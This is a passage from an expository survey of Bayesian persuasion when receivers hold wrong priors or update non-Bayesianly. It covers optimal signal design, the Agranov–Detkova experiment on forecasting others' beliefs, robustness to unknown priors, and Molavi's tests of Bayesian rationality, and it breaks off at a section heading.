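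If the first assumption fails, the average can overshoot the truth. Suppose the damage is 0, 1 or 2 dollars, with true probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the receiver's prior is 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. Her prior mean is 1.35 and the true mean is 1. A signal that reveals only whether there is any damage moves her mean to 0 or 1.5. There is damage 60 percent of the time, so her mean after the signal is 0.9 on average. This is below the true mean because, when there is damage, she underestimates the chance that it is 2 dollars rather than 1.

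Kartik and colleagues give separate assumptions for each result. Ordered priors rule out overshooting under any signal. For the average to move in the right direction, the signal must have the monotone property, but the priors can satisfy a weaker ordering, in which the receiver either overestimates the probability that the state exceeds each level or underestimates it at every level. Ranking more and less informative signals requires ordered priors, and only the more informative signal must have the monotone property.

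### Two people who each expect to be proved right

Suppose Alice believes a defendant is guilty with probability 0.2 and Bob believes it with probability 0.8. They agree to run a test that gives the right answer equally often for guilty and innocent defendants, and both know its accuracy. Each expects their own belief to stay where it is on average, and expects the other's to move:

| Accuracy of the test | Alice's forecast of Bob's average belief | Bob's forecast of Alice's average belief | Gap that each expects |
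|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (uninformative) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 65% | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

Both of them should therefore welcome the test and prefer the most accurate one available. They also agree that it will narrow the gap, but each expects only the other's average belief to move. Liang points out that these forecasts are subjective and cannot both be correct. Both are wrong if half of all defendants are guilty. The 90 percent test then brings Bob's average down to 0.64 and Alice's up to 0.36, and the gap is still 0.28.

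The gap shrinks on average, but a particular result can widen it. If Alice starts at 0.02 and Bob at 0.25, a positive result from the 90 percent test moves them to 0.16 and 0.75. Only a long run of evidence reliably removes the disagreement. Liang gives a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins showing that two people who agree on what is impossible eventually assign similar probabilities to all future events.

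This optimism can make people want more evidence or less. Alonso and Câmara cite several earlier models in which open disagreement makes people keener to gather information, because each expects it to support their own view. Kartik and colleagues show the opposite effect with sellers who have some private information about their own quality and can pay for a public test. Buyers initially judge everyone who takes the test as a group, so they overrate the weakest sellers in it. A seller who is barely willing to take the test expects an accurate one to correct this, so fewer sellers take a more informative test. A monopolist who sells a single test may therefore earn the most from a completely uninformative one.

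### How well people predict other people's beliefs

Agranov and Detkova (2025), in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested the theorem in an online experiment with about 600 US adults recruited on Prolific in January 2024. Participants judged twelve true-or-false statements, for example that rhino horn is made of keratin, or that the United States spent more than 10 percent of its 2023 federal budget on foreign aid. They already disagreed about these statements, so the experimenters did not have to create disagreement.

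In the first part, every participant went through six statements. For each one they reported the probability that it was true, saw a signal that was correct 65 or 90 percent of the time, and reported a new probability. They knew the signal's accuracy. The second part covered the other six statements and differed by treatment:

| Treatment | Participants | Task in the second part |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 201 | update their own beliefs again |
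| T1 | 198 | see an earlier participant's prior, the accuracy and the signal, then predict that person's posterior |
| T2 | 202 | see the prior and the accuracy but no signal, then predict the average posterior |

The earlier participants came from T0, and the experimenters chose cases with priors of 10, 20, 60, 70, 90 and 100 percent. Participants in T1 and T2 also reported their own prior for each statement. They received a fixed fee and a chance at a $10 bonus that rewarded accurate answers.

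T2 tests these predictions directly. When the two priors were within 5 percentage points of each other, participants expected almost no change in the other person's average belief, as Bayes plausibility requires. The mean predicted change was not significantly different from zero for the 65 percent signal and was about 4 points for the 90 percent signal.

When the priors differed by more than 5 points, participants expected the evidence to bring the other person closer to them, as the theorem predicts. The average distance between a participant's prior and the other person's belief was 39.8 points before the signal. Participants expected it to fall to 27.3 points after a 65 percent signal and to 24.8 after a 90 percent one. The difference between these two expected distances was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

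Accuracy should have affected participants' predictions much more than it did. Under Bayes' rule, a signal that is 65 percent accurate closes on average at most 9 percent of the distance between the priors, whatever the receiver's prior, while one that is 90 percent accurate can close up to 64 percent. Participants expected the weak signal to close about 31 percent and the strong one about 38 percent. They expected the strong signal to do clearly better only when the priors were more than 40 points apart. In those cases, they expected it to cut the average distance from 67.9 points to 34.0, compared with 42.4 for the weak signal. On the politically charged statements, accuracy made no difference to their predictions.

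Agranov and Detkova conclude that participants thought other people's beliefs respond less to signals than Bayes' rule implies. This fits how little the predictions changed with the signal's accuracy, but on average participants expected the weak signal to move people much further than Bayes' rule allows.

#### Why accuracy mattered so little

Much of the explanation is that participants did not use Bayes' rule themselves and did not expect others to. Agranov and Detkova fit David Grether's model, in which the log posterior odds equal c times the log prior odds plus d times the log likelihood ratio of the signal. Under Bayes' rule, c and d are both 1. For the participants' own updating, they estimate c = 0.55 and d = 0.46, so participants gave too little weight to both their priors and the evidence. Participants' predictions in T1 implied c = 0.31 and d = 0.43 for others.

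Applying these weights to Bob, with a prior of 0.8, shows the effect. Alice's prior of 0.2 determines how often each message occurs in every row:

| How Bob updates | Average after a 65% signal | Average after a 90% signal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| As participants did | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| As participants expected others to | 0.59 | 0.48 |

If a person gives too little weight to his prior, his belief moves towards 0.5 even when the evidence is weak. With the participants' weights, a 65 percent signal takes Bob from 0.8 to 0.74 if it supports his prior and to 0.62 if it does not, so his belief falls either way. He also underreacts to the strong signal, so the weak and strong signals look more alike to him than they are. Agranov and Detkova find that most of the insensitivity to accuracy comes from these flattened posteriors, and little from errors about how often each message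 occurs.

Under Bayes' rule, someone who is 100 percent certain never changes their belief. But participants who had reported being certain lowered their belief to 63 percent on average when a signal contradicted them, and participants in T1 predicted similar drops for others.

#### The size of the errors

The predictions were close to how people actually updated. Agranov and Detkova estimate that the error in the predicted average posterior was at most 7 percentage points for the 90 percent signal, except when priors were extreme. The largest error was 12 points, when one person's prior was 0.01 and the other's was 0.99, and the forecaster expected the other person to move 12 points further towards her than he would. Results for the 65 percent signal were similar. These figures come from the fitted model because the raw predictions also depend on the forecaster's own view of whether the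 statement is true.

The theorem assumes that Alice learns nothing from Bob's disagreement. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026), a revised version of the study, finds signs that participants did learn something. Their predictions fit well if they calculated the message frequencies from a prior halfway between their own and the other person's, although their own prior mattered more. The revision also estimates that participants expected the more accurate signal to bring the other person closer only if the two priors were at least about 34 points apart.

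Two people who moderately disagree may therefore each expect evidence to persuade the other, yet see little reason to look for better evidence. Agranov and Detkova suggest that this could discourage people from sharing information with those who disagree with them. The experiment measured forecasts but did not let participants choose or share a source, so it does not show whether they would act this way.

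## Choosing the signal when the receiver's prior is wrong

With a shared prior, the prosecutor gives each posterior a value and takes the concave closure of these values at the prior. When the judge's prior is wrong, he can use the same method, but he has to write his payoff as a function of the correct posterior ν, because only the correct posteriors have to average to the true prior. The judge's verdict still depends on her own posterior μ.

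For each correct posterior ν, he

1. converts ν into the judge's posterior μ, by multiplying each state's probability by q(ω)/p(ω) and rescaling,
2. finds the action a*(μ) that she takes at that belief, and
3. averages his payoff from that action over the states, weighting them by ν, because ν gives the true frequency of each state.

This gives a new value function,

w(ν) = Σ ν(ω) v(a*(μ), ω).

Alonso and Câmara show that the sender's best payoff equals the concave closure of w at the true prior p. As with a shared prior, he gains from persuasion exactly when the closure lies above w at p, and he never needs more messages than there are states or actions.

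The prosecutor can also find his best signal by using the judge's prior in place of his own and multiplying his payoff in each state by r(ω) = p(ω)/q(ω). If 30 percent of defendants are guilty and the judge believes 40 percent are, he should choose as if he agreed with her but got 0.75 from convicting a guilty defendant and 1.17 from convicting an innocent one. Any method for the shared-prior problem then works, although Alonso and Câmara warn that the altered payoffs are often hard to interpret.

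### The prosecutor's best investigation

The judge convicts when her own belief is at least 0.5. Her odds of guilt are then 1, so the correct odds are k, the ratio of the true prior odds to hers. The correct posterior is k/(1 + k), and w jumps from 0 to 1 there. The closure rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to that jump, so for a judge with q below 0.5 its height at p is

p(1 + k)/k = p + (1 − p) q/(1 − q).

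The first term is the guilty defendants, all of whom she convicts. The second is the innocent defendants whom the investigation can add before she stops convicting. When 30 percent of defendants are guilty, the results are:

| Judge's prior | Innocent defendants reported "guilty" | Correct belief after "guilty" | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.632 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
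| 0.3 | 42.9% | 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 0.391 | 76.7% | 53.3% |

All three judges expect to gain nothing from the investigation, because each is indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever she convicts. Only the judge with the correct prior is right about this. Without evidence, each would acquit everyone and be right 70 percent of the time. The investigation makes the judge who underestimates guilt more accurate than that, because the prosecutor has to give her stronger evidence. It makes the judge who overestimates guilt less accurate, even though she understands the investigation perfectly.

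The share of innocent defendants reported as guilty, q/(1 − q), does not depend on p, so the prosecutor does not need to know how many defendants are guilty. This result depends on having two states and a sender who always wants the same action. With more states, he has to decide which unfavourable states to mix with the favourable ones, and he does best to give priority to those that occur more often than the receiver expects.

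### When the sender wants the highest average belief

Suppose again that the prosecutor thinks the judge's threshold for conviction is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The conviction rate he expects is then her average posterior. If her prior q differs from the correct prior p, a more informative investigation moves that average further from q towards p.

Suppose the judge's conviction rate equals his belief that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor should then reveal everything if the true share of guilty defendants, p, exceeds the judge's prior, q. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, full disclosure raises the conviction rate from 20 to 30 percent. If q exceeds p, the prosecutor should reveal nothing. If p is still 0.3 but q is 0.4, the judge convicts 40 percent of defendants when he sees no evidence, and any informative investigation lowers that rate.

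With three or more states, partial disclosure is often better than either full disclosure or none. In Alonso and Câmara's example from the last section, a policy's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, the politician's prior (here the true one) is (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) and the bureaucrat's is (0.10, 0.40, 0.50). If the politician wants the bureaucrat to expect a high benefit, full disclosure lowers that expectation on average, while an optimal study reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5.

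Alonso and Câmara, in their *Online Appendix*, give a procedure for finding the best study when the sender's payoff is linear in the receiver's expectation. It assigns each pair of states a pooling value:

(r(lower state) − r(higher state)) × (higher state − lower state).

This is positive when the receiver overestimates the higher state relative to the lower one, so that leaving her unsure between the two keeps her expectation too high. If there are three states, and silence is not already optimal, the procedure is:

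- If no pooling value is positive, reveal everything.
- Otherwise, never leave the receiver unsure between the two states with the lowest pooling value. Divide the third state between their two messages in whatever proportion gives the highest payoff.

In the example, r is 8.5 in state 1, 0.25 in state 1.5 and 0.1 in state 2. The pooling value is 4.125 for states 1 and 1.5, 0.075 for states 1.5 and 2, and 8.4 for states 1 and 2. The best study therefore separates state 1.5 from state 2 and pools all of state 1 with state 2.

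Full disclosure may not be best even when the receiver's expectation is too low. Suppose the damage in a lawsuit is 0, 1 or 2 dollars with true probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and a judge's prior is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Her prior mean is 0.65, while the true mean is 1. A lawyer who reveals everything raises her average estimate to 1. If he reveals only whether the damage is 2 dollars, he raises it to 1.1, because when she learns that the damage is not 2, she thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely, although 0 is twice as common. If the lawyer's payoff rises linearly with her estimate, full disclosure is optimal exactly when r, the true probability of a state divided by its prior probability, never falls as the state rises. Here r is 0.89, 0.44 and 4, so it falls between states 0 and 1.

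### When persuasion pays for almost every pair of priors

Alonso and Câmara's best-known result is that persuasion helps the sender for almost every pair of priors, even where it would be useless if the priors were equal. The conditions are:

- There are at least three states, and both priors give every state positive probability.
- The receiver's action depends on her beliefs only through her expectation of the state (or of some other numerical quantity), and changes smoothly with it.
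- The sender's payoff in each state is a smooth function of the action.
- For almost every prior the receiver might have, there is at least one state in which a small change in her action would change the sender's payoff.

"Smooth" means twice continuously differentiable. "Almost every" means that, for any given receiver's prior, the true priors that are exceptions form only a thin set. With three states, for example, the possible priors form a triangle, and the exceptions lie on lines within it.

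The result follows from a test for a particular pair of priors. For each state ω, we take the sender's gain from an action slightly higher than the one the receiver would choose without evidence, multiply it by r(ω), and plot the product against ω. Persuasion helps if the points do not all lie on a single line that is flat or slopes downwards. The result needs a third state because two points always lie on a line.

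To see why the test works, consider a sender who always wants a higher action. He can start from a study with two results that the receiver considers equally likely and that leave her expectation unchanged. Because the priors differ, he can usually choose the study so that one result is actually more likely than the other. He then adjusts the study slightly, so that the more likely result raises her action a little and the other lowers it by the same amount. His gain is proportional to the size of the adjustment. If his payoff is concave, he also loses something from the variation in her action, but that loss is proportional to the square of the adjustment, so a small enough adjustment always benefits him.

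For example, suppose the bureaucrat's effort is the square root of the benefit they expect. This function is concave, so with a shared prior the politician would commission no study. With the priors above, studying whether the benefit is 1.5 raises average effort from 1.30 to 1.34.

The result holds even when the sender wants the receiver to do as badly as possible. Suppose the receiver estimates the benefit and loses the square of the error, and the sender gains what the receiver loses. With a shared prior, the sender would stay silent, because evidence cannot raise the expected loss. With the priors above, the receiver estimates 1.7 without evidence and loses 0.425 on average. After the same study, the average loss rises to 0.592. The study helps the receiver when the benefit is 1.5, but otherwise it leads the receiver to raise an estimate that is usually already too high.

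Alonso and Câmara suggest that their result may explain why industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying model, which assumes equal priors, does not explain this. If the lobbyist and the politician have different priors, a partly revealing study is often best for the lobbyist. When the sender always wants a higher action and his payoff is concave, the more favourable a result of the best study is to him, the more the receiver underestimates how often it will occur.

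Another example is the trials of body cameras by some US police departments, in which every officer could watch the recording before writing a report. Critics thought this would influence the reports. The designers could have tested this at no extra cost by having some officers write their reports before watching, but chose not to. Their choice fits the theory, although they may have had other reasons.

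#### Where the result stops

The theorem guarantees a gain, but that gain is close to zero when the two priors are nearly equal and the sender would reveal nothing under a shared prior.

The smoothness conditions also exclude the courtroom example, where the verdict jumps at a belief of 0.5. For the half of possible priors that are 0.5 or more, the judge convicts without evidence, so the prosecutor cannot gain from persuading her, whatever the true prior is.

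With two states, persuasion can be useless for every pair of priors even if the payoffs are smooth. This happens exactly when, for each state, the sender's payoff in that state multiplied by the receiver's probability for it is a concave function of her beliefs. Alonso and Câmara give an example in which the receiver wants her action to match the state, which is either low or high. The sender has his own ideal action for each state, and each player loses the square of the distance between the receiver's action and that player's ideal. Persuasion never helps if the sender's ideal is at or above the high state when the state is low, and at or below the low state when the state is high. Any evidence then moves the receiver's action in the direction the sender does not want.

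### A receiver who overlooks a connection between two facts

In these examples the sender mostly has the same aim in every state. Senkov and Kerman study a sender whose aim depends on the state, and ask who gains when the receiver's prior is wrong. Their receiver is the company that wrongly treats a project's sustainability and profitability as independent, and so believes that 10.5 percent of projects are both, when the true share is 15 percent.

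The company wants to continue profitable projects and end the rest. It hires a consultant who wants to continue sustainable projects and end the rest. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the decision is the one they want and 0 otherwise. They agree about projects that are both sustainable and profitable, and about projects that are neither.

If the company had the correct prior, the consultant could recommend continuing every sustainable project and a third of the profitable but unsustainable ones, and the company would be just willing to follow the recommendation. With its actual prior, the company overestimates how many sustainable projects lose money, so it needs stronger evidence that a recommended project is profitable. The consultant's best response is to recommend 72 percent of the profitable but unsustainable projects instead of a third. The company then makes better decisions, and the consultant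 is worse off.

The error helps the company only because sustainable projects are more likely than others to be profitable. If sustainability makes profit less likely, the same error hurts it. The last two rows below apply Senkov and Kerman's formulas to an illustrative case in which only 5 percent of projects are both sustainable and profitable:

| Projects that are both | Company's belief | Consultant's payoff | Company's payoff |
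|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% (correct) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 15% | 10.5% | 0.892 | 0.758 |
| 5% | 5% (correct) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 10.5% | 0.829 | 0.621 |

The company would get 0.70 by ending every project without advice, so in the last row it would do better to ignore the consultant. One party's gain always equals the other's loss, because both get what they want when they agree and exactly one does when they disagree. Senkov and Kerman prove for this two-by-two setting that the error harms the receiver and helps the sender if it makes the states in which they agree look too likely, and does the reverse if it makes those states look too unlikely. In some cases neither party's payoff changes, because the consultant gets their way in every state regardless of the error.

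### Other distortions of belief

The same method handles errors other than a wrong prior, as long as a fixed rule converts the correct posterior into the receiver's. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, say that such an updating rule "systematically distorts" beliefs. The sender uses that rule for the conversion in step 1, then evaluates the closure at the true prior as before.

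The underreacting judge from the first section, for example, moves her belief half as far from 0.3 as Bayes' rule requires. She reaches 0.5 when the correct posterior is 0.7, so the prosecutor can get at most 0.3/0.7, or 42.9 percent, of defendants convicted.

De Clippel and Zhang also show that a rule belongs to the class if and only if the receiver ends up with the same belief after any two messages whose likelihoods are proportional across the states, even if the messages come from different signals. For example, one message might be half as likely as the other in every state. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior after two such messages. David Grether's rule, which the experiment in the last section used, satisfies this condition, as do several forms of motivated reasoning.

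Correlation neglect means treating related pieces of evidence as independent. When a receiver does this, the correct posterior does not determine the receiver's belief, so the sender cannot use the closure method. In de Clippel and Zhang's example, a two-part message leaves the correct probability of a state at 0.5 in every version of the signal, but a receiver who treats the two parts as independent puts it anywhere from 0.69 to 0.80, depending on how closely they are related. De Clippel and Zhang cite work by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin showing that a sender can come close to getting such a receiver to do whatever the sender wants in every state.

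The closure method can still work when recommending an action is no longer enough. Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be innocent, guilty of manslaughter or guilty of murder, and a judge overreacts to evidence by squaring every likelihood. She convicts unless her probability of innocence is at least 0.6. The prosecutor sends one message in half of the innocent cases and half of the manslaughter cases, and another in the other half of the innocent cases and half of the murder cases. After either message, she puts innocence at 1/2 and convicts. If the prosecutor merges them into a single message, "convict", its likelihoods given innocence, manslaughter and murder are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. She squares these to 1, 1/4 and 1/4, puts innocence at 2/3 and acquits, whereas a Bayesian judge would still put innocence at 1/2.

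De Clippel and Zhang prove that the sender only needs to recommend actions whenever the conversion turns straight lines of beliefs into straight lines. This condition is also necessary if there are at least three states and the conversion never maps two different beliefs to the same belief. The conversion that results from a wrong prior satisfies the condition. The sender never needs more messages than there are states under any conversion that satisfies it.

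De Clippel and Zhang show that receivers who make mistakes are not, in general, easier or harder to persuade. If two different rules in the class can both be inverted, neither is better for the sender across all possible payoffs. For example, a prosecutor prefers a judge who overestimates guilt, but a defence lawyer who chose the evidence would prefer one who underestimates it.

#### Evidence in stages

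The closure method assumes a single signal. If the receiver is Bayesian with a wrong prior, the sender gains nothing by using more, because the receiver's odds are wrong by the same factor at every stage. For other updating rules, *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2026 version) shows when a sequence of signals can do better. Under some regularity conditions, the sender is indifferent between one signal and several, whatever the payoffs, exactly when the rule is "divisible". A rule is divisible if the receiver reaches the same belief whether she processes two pieces of evidence together or one after the other. Grether's rule is divisible only if c, the weight on the prior, equals 1. Overreacting or underreacting to the evidence does not by itself make the rule indivisible.

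If a judge neglects base rates (c below 1), her belief moves towards 0.5 every time she updates, even if the message is uninformative. Suppose c is 0.5, she gives the evidence its proper weight, and 30 percent of defendants are guilty. With one investigation, the prosecutor can get 75.8 percent of defendants convicted. If he first gives her a report that contains no information, he can get 86.6 percent convicted, and after two such reports 93 percent. As he adds more empty reports, the rate approaches 100 percent. The paper treats this seemingly unnatural outcome as a reason to limit the number of stages or use a different updating rule.

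Linear underreaction is not divisible either, so for some payoffs the sender does strictly better with a sequence of signals.

### When the sender does not know the receiver's prior

So far the sender has known exactly how wrong the receiver is. His best signal depends heavily on this knowledge. The investigation built for a judge with a prior of 0.3 reports 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty. If her prior is actually 0.29, her belief after a "guilty" report is

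0.29 / (0.29 + 0.71 × 3/7) = 0.488,

so she acquits everyone. An error of one percentage point reduces the conviction rate from 60 percent to zero. The optimal signal leaves the receiver indifferent, so any error in the wrong direction changes her action.

The prosecutor can fix this by giving up a few convictions. If he knows that the judge's prior is 0.29, he reports 40.8 percent of innocent defendants as guilty instead of 42.9 percent, and the conviction rate is 58.6 percent. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) describes a general version of this fix, called static robustification. The sender takes a signal designed for an estimate of the prior and modifies it to sometimes fully reveal the state. The remaining recommendations are then at least as persuasive at the receiver's actual prior as the original ones were at the estimate. In the courtroom, the prosecutor clears some innocent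 defendants whom the original investigation would have reported as guilty.

If the sender can put probabilities on the receiver's possible priors, the closure method still applies. Alonso and Câmara average the sender's payoff at each correct posterior over those priors, then take the closure. Suppose 30 percent of defendants are guilty and the judge's prior is either 0.2 or 0.3. With an investigation designed for a prior of 0.2, either judge convicts 47.5 percent of defendants. With one designed for 0.3, a judge whose prior is 0.3 convicts 60 percent, and a judge whose prior is 0.2 convicts nobody. The prosecutor should choose the second investigation only if the chance of facing the more sceptical judge is below about 21 percent. In the smooth setting where persuasion almost always benefits the sender, Alonso and Câmara show in their appendix that it still does under this kind of uncertainty,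 provided the possible priors are not too spread out.

#### The worst case

A sender without such probabilities can choose the signal that does best against the least favourable prior. In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, Svetlana Kosterina solves this problem for a receiver who acts only if her expectation of the state is at least a*. The sender knows only that she gives a probability of at least β to states at or above some level α, which is higher than a*. The optimal signal always recommends action in states above a*. In a lower state ω, it does so with probability

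β(α − a*) / ((1 − β)(a* − ω)), or 1 if this is greater than 1.

If the only states are innocence (0) and guilt (1), and a* is 0.5, the formula reduces to β/(1 − β). This value gives the investigation designed for the most sceptical judge the prosecutor considers possible.

With many states, the solution looks quite different from the usual one. Suppose a drug's safety lies between 0.1 and 1, and a regulator approves it if its expected safety is at least 0.5. The company knows only that the regulator gives a probability of at least 0.3 to safety of 0.8 or more. The optimal study recommends approval for:

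| Safety of the drug | Chance of a recommendation to approve |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 64% |
| about 0.37 or more | 100% |

If the company and the regulator shared a known prior, the study would recommend every drug above some cut-off and none below it. With an unknown prior, the company cannot recommend middling drugs more often by giving up on the worst ones. If it recommended drugs with safety 0.3 more than 64 percent of the time, a regulator who gave probability 0.3 to safety 0.8 and 0.7 to safety 0.3 would reject every recommended drug. A limit of this kind applies separately at each level of safety, and the company does best to recommend drugs at each level as often as the limit allows. The company gets fewer approvals than it would if it knew the prior, but even the least safe drugs are sometimes approved.

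The solution does not depend on the true prior. It is also the best signal for persuading every member of a large group whose priors cover all the possibilities.

Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, uses data to narrow the set of possible priors. The sender observes how often people with the receiver's preferences have taken each action, but not what evidence they saw. She then guards against every prior that could explain those frequencies. With two states, this problem has a saddle point, so the robust signal is also a best signal against a single worst prior. With two actions and many states, there is no saddle point, and the sender cannot reduce the problem to one worst prior.

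#### Receivers who only nearly optimise

Another approach allows for small errors in the receiver's choice of action without modelling their source. A slightly wrong prior, a slightly misjudged payoff and an imperfect randomising device can all lead the receiver to take an action that looks slightly worse for her than the one the sender expected. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* assumes that the receiver may take any action whose expected payoff is within δ of the best, and seeks the signal that gives the sender the highest payoff in the worst case.

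In the courtroom, the prosecutor must make the judge prefer conviction by more than δ. If δ is 0.05, he has to raise her belief to just over 0.525, and he wins convictions against about 57 percent of defendants instead of 60 percent. The same investigation would also persuade any judge whose prior is at least 0.28 to convict.

Efficient algorithms find the sender's best signal when there are few states or few actions. In general, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact optimum unless P = NP, but an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, only slightly slower than polynomial time, gets within any chosen margin of the best payoff. A sender who only recommends actions can lose half of the achievable payoff, even with two actions and three states.

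#### Learning from the receiver's reactions

A sender who faces the same problem repeatedly can learn from the receiver's actions. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) studies a sender who knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs. In each round, she commits to a signal, sees the state, sends a message and observes the receiver's action. The receiver's prior is correct in this model.

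They measure the sender's performance by regret, which is the total payoff she loses by not using the best signal from the start. Their algorithm keeps regret to the order of √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve a lower order. With 100 times as many rounds, the total loss is about 10 times as large, so the loss per round falls to about a tenth.

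A sender who is even slightly wrong about the point at which the receiver changes her action can lose most of the payoff, as the judge with a prior of 0.29 illustrates. Estimating the prior and the payoffs separately would always leave some error, so the algorithm finds the switching points directly. A prosecutor could do this by varying the share of innocent defendants whom the investigation reports as guilty until he finds the largest share at which the judge still convicts. He would then know the best investigation without learning her prior or how sure she must be to convict.

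When the sender experiments in this way, the receiver sometimes refuses to do what the sender wants. Bacchiocchi and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2021 algorithm by Zu and others, for a sender who knows the receiver's payoffs but not the prior. That algorithm's regret also grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but with high probability the receiver is willing to follow its recommendation in every round.

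## Deciding whether observed beliefs fit any subjective model

An outside analyst usually has less information than a prosecutor who runs many investigations and can watch how the judge reacts to each one. Suppose a large group of judges all start with the same prior, and the analyst can see what share of them hold each belief after the evidence, but not what messages they saw or how they interpreted them. The analyst wants to know whether all the judges could be using Bayes' rule.

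In the example from an earlier section, the judges start at 0.5, and afterwards 90 percent of them are at 0.8 and 10 percent are at 0.2. A wrong belief about how many defendants are guilty cannot produce these numbers, so the judges either misunderstood the signal or did not use Bayes' rule. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, shows that an analyst can almost never tell which from the beliefs alone. To reject Bayes' rule, the analyst must first assume something about what the judges expected to see. The later version of the paper, *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, compares three such assumptions.

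### The judges' own expectations

Let Q(s) again be the probability that a judge gave to message s before she saw it. As with a wrong prior, a Bayesian's posteriors average to her prior at the frequencies she expects:

Σ Q(s) μ_s(ω) = q(ω) for every state ω,

where the sum runs over every message she thought possible. Economists call beliefs with this property a martingale. But the analyst sees the true frequencies, τ(s), and these match her expectations only if she forecasts the messages correctly.

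Conversely, any probabilities Q(s) that satisfy the equation yield a signal model for the judge, by the construction used earlier for a correct prior, so the analyst only has to find one suitable Q. Q must give positive probability to every message that actually arrives, because Bayes' rule does not restrict the posterior after a message the judge thought impossible.

### Three tests, from strictest to loosest

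If the analyst assumes that the judges know how often each message occurs, then Q equals τ and the average posterior must equal the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that this condition, called Bayes plausibility, is the only restriction in this case.

He might assume only that the judges know which messages can occur. Q can then be any set of positive weights on the observed posteriors that add up to one, and the prior must equal the weighted average for some such set. This means the prior must lie in the relative interior of the posteriors' convex hull. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the posteriors, and its relative interior excludes the edges, where at least one posterior would have no weight. With two states, the prior must lie strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless the judges' beliefs never change. *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*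 (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) derived this condition for finitely many states and messages, and Molavi extends it to infinitely many.

Finally, he might assume nothing about the judges' expectations, except that no message arrives more than some fixed number of times as often as they expect. Writing m for the average posterior, Molavi shows that the beliefs then fit some model if and only if there is a constant c such that

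m(ω) ≤ c q(ω) for every state ω.

With finitely many states, this condition requires only that the judges never give weight to a state their prior excluded. If the prior gives every state positive probability, any distribution of posteriors satisfies it.

Three groups of judges with a prior of 0.5 show how far apart the tests are:

| Beliefs after the evidence | Average | Judges know the message frequencies | Judges know which messages can occur | No such assumption |
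|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8, equally often | 0.5 | fits | fits | fits |
| 0.2 for 10%, 0.8 for 90% | 0.74 | fails | fits | fits |
| 0.8 for 25%, 1 for 75% | 0.95 | fails | fails | fits |

The judges in the middle row could be Bayesians who expected each message half the time. No subjective model fits the judges in the last row, because both messages make them more confident of guilt, and no weighted average of 0.8 and 1 equals their prior of 0.5. The example comes from Molavi.

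#### Checking the convex hull with more than two states

With more than two states, beliefs can fail to fit any subjective model even if each prior probability lies within the range of the posterior ones. Suppose a judge's prior for innocence, manslaughter and murder is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and her posterior is always (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) or (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Each prior probability lies between the two posterior ones, but no weighted average of the posteriors equals the prior. Only equal weights give 0.5 for innocence, and they give 0.3 for manslaughter and 0.2 for murder instead of 0.25 for each.

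van Fraassen and Halpern offer another way to see the failure. They start from a philosophical requirement, that a person's probabilities should be able to match the proportions in some population, and show that it holds exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. This is equivalent to requiring that the prior expected value of any quantity lie within the range of its posterior expected values. Consider a bet that pays 1 if the crime was manslaughter and costs 2 if it was murder. It is worth −0.1 to the judge at both posteriors but −0.25 at her prior. A bookmaker who knew this could charge her 0.25 to take the bet off her hands and later pay her 0.1 to take it back.

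### A message that never arrives

The judges who end up at 0.8 or 1 fit no model in which these are the only two possibilities. Molavi's solution is to suppose that they also expected a third message, which never comes. The construction has three steps:

1. Find the smallest c that satisfies the bound. The average posterior gives guilt 0.95 and innocence 0.05, and the prior gives each 0.5, so c = 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.
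2. Suppose the judges expected each message that does arrive 1/c times as often as it really occurs.
3. Give the remaining probability, 1 − 1/c, to the message that never arrives, and choose the belief it would lead to so that the prior comes out right.

The result is:

| | Message leading to 0.8 | Message leading to 1 | Message that never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
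| Frequency the judges expect | 0.132 | 0.395 | 0.474 |
| Belief in guilt | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The judges' beliefs would average 0.5 if the investigation's results occurred as often as the judges expect. They think the investigation has a 47 percent chance of clearing the defendant, but it never does, so every judge's belief in guilt rises even though each applies Bayes' rule correctly.

After the second step, the messages that arrive account for m(ω)/c of the prior probability of each state ω. The third step is possible because the bound ensures that this amount never exceeds q(ω). The bound is also necessary. If no message occurs more than c times as often as the judges expect, the average posterior at true frequencies is at most c times the average at expected frequencies, and the average at expected frequencies cannot exceed the prior.

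Other models fit too. In Molavi's example, the judges expect the three messages with probabilities 0.3125, 0.25 and 0.4375. These probabilities match the construction in the 2021 version of the proof, which pairs each message that arrives with one that does not. The prior of 0.5 is an average of 0.8 and 0 with weights 0.625 and 0.375, and also an average of 1 and 0 with equal weights. Giving the two pairs equal weight produces the three probabilities.

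#### How strange the expectations have to be

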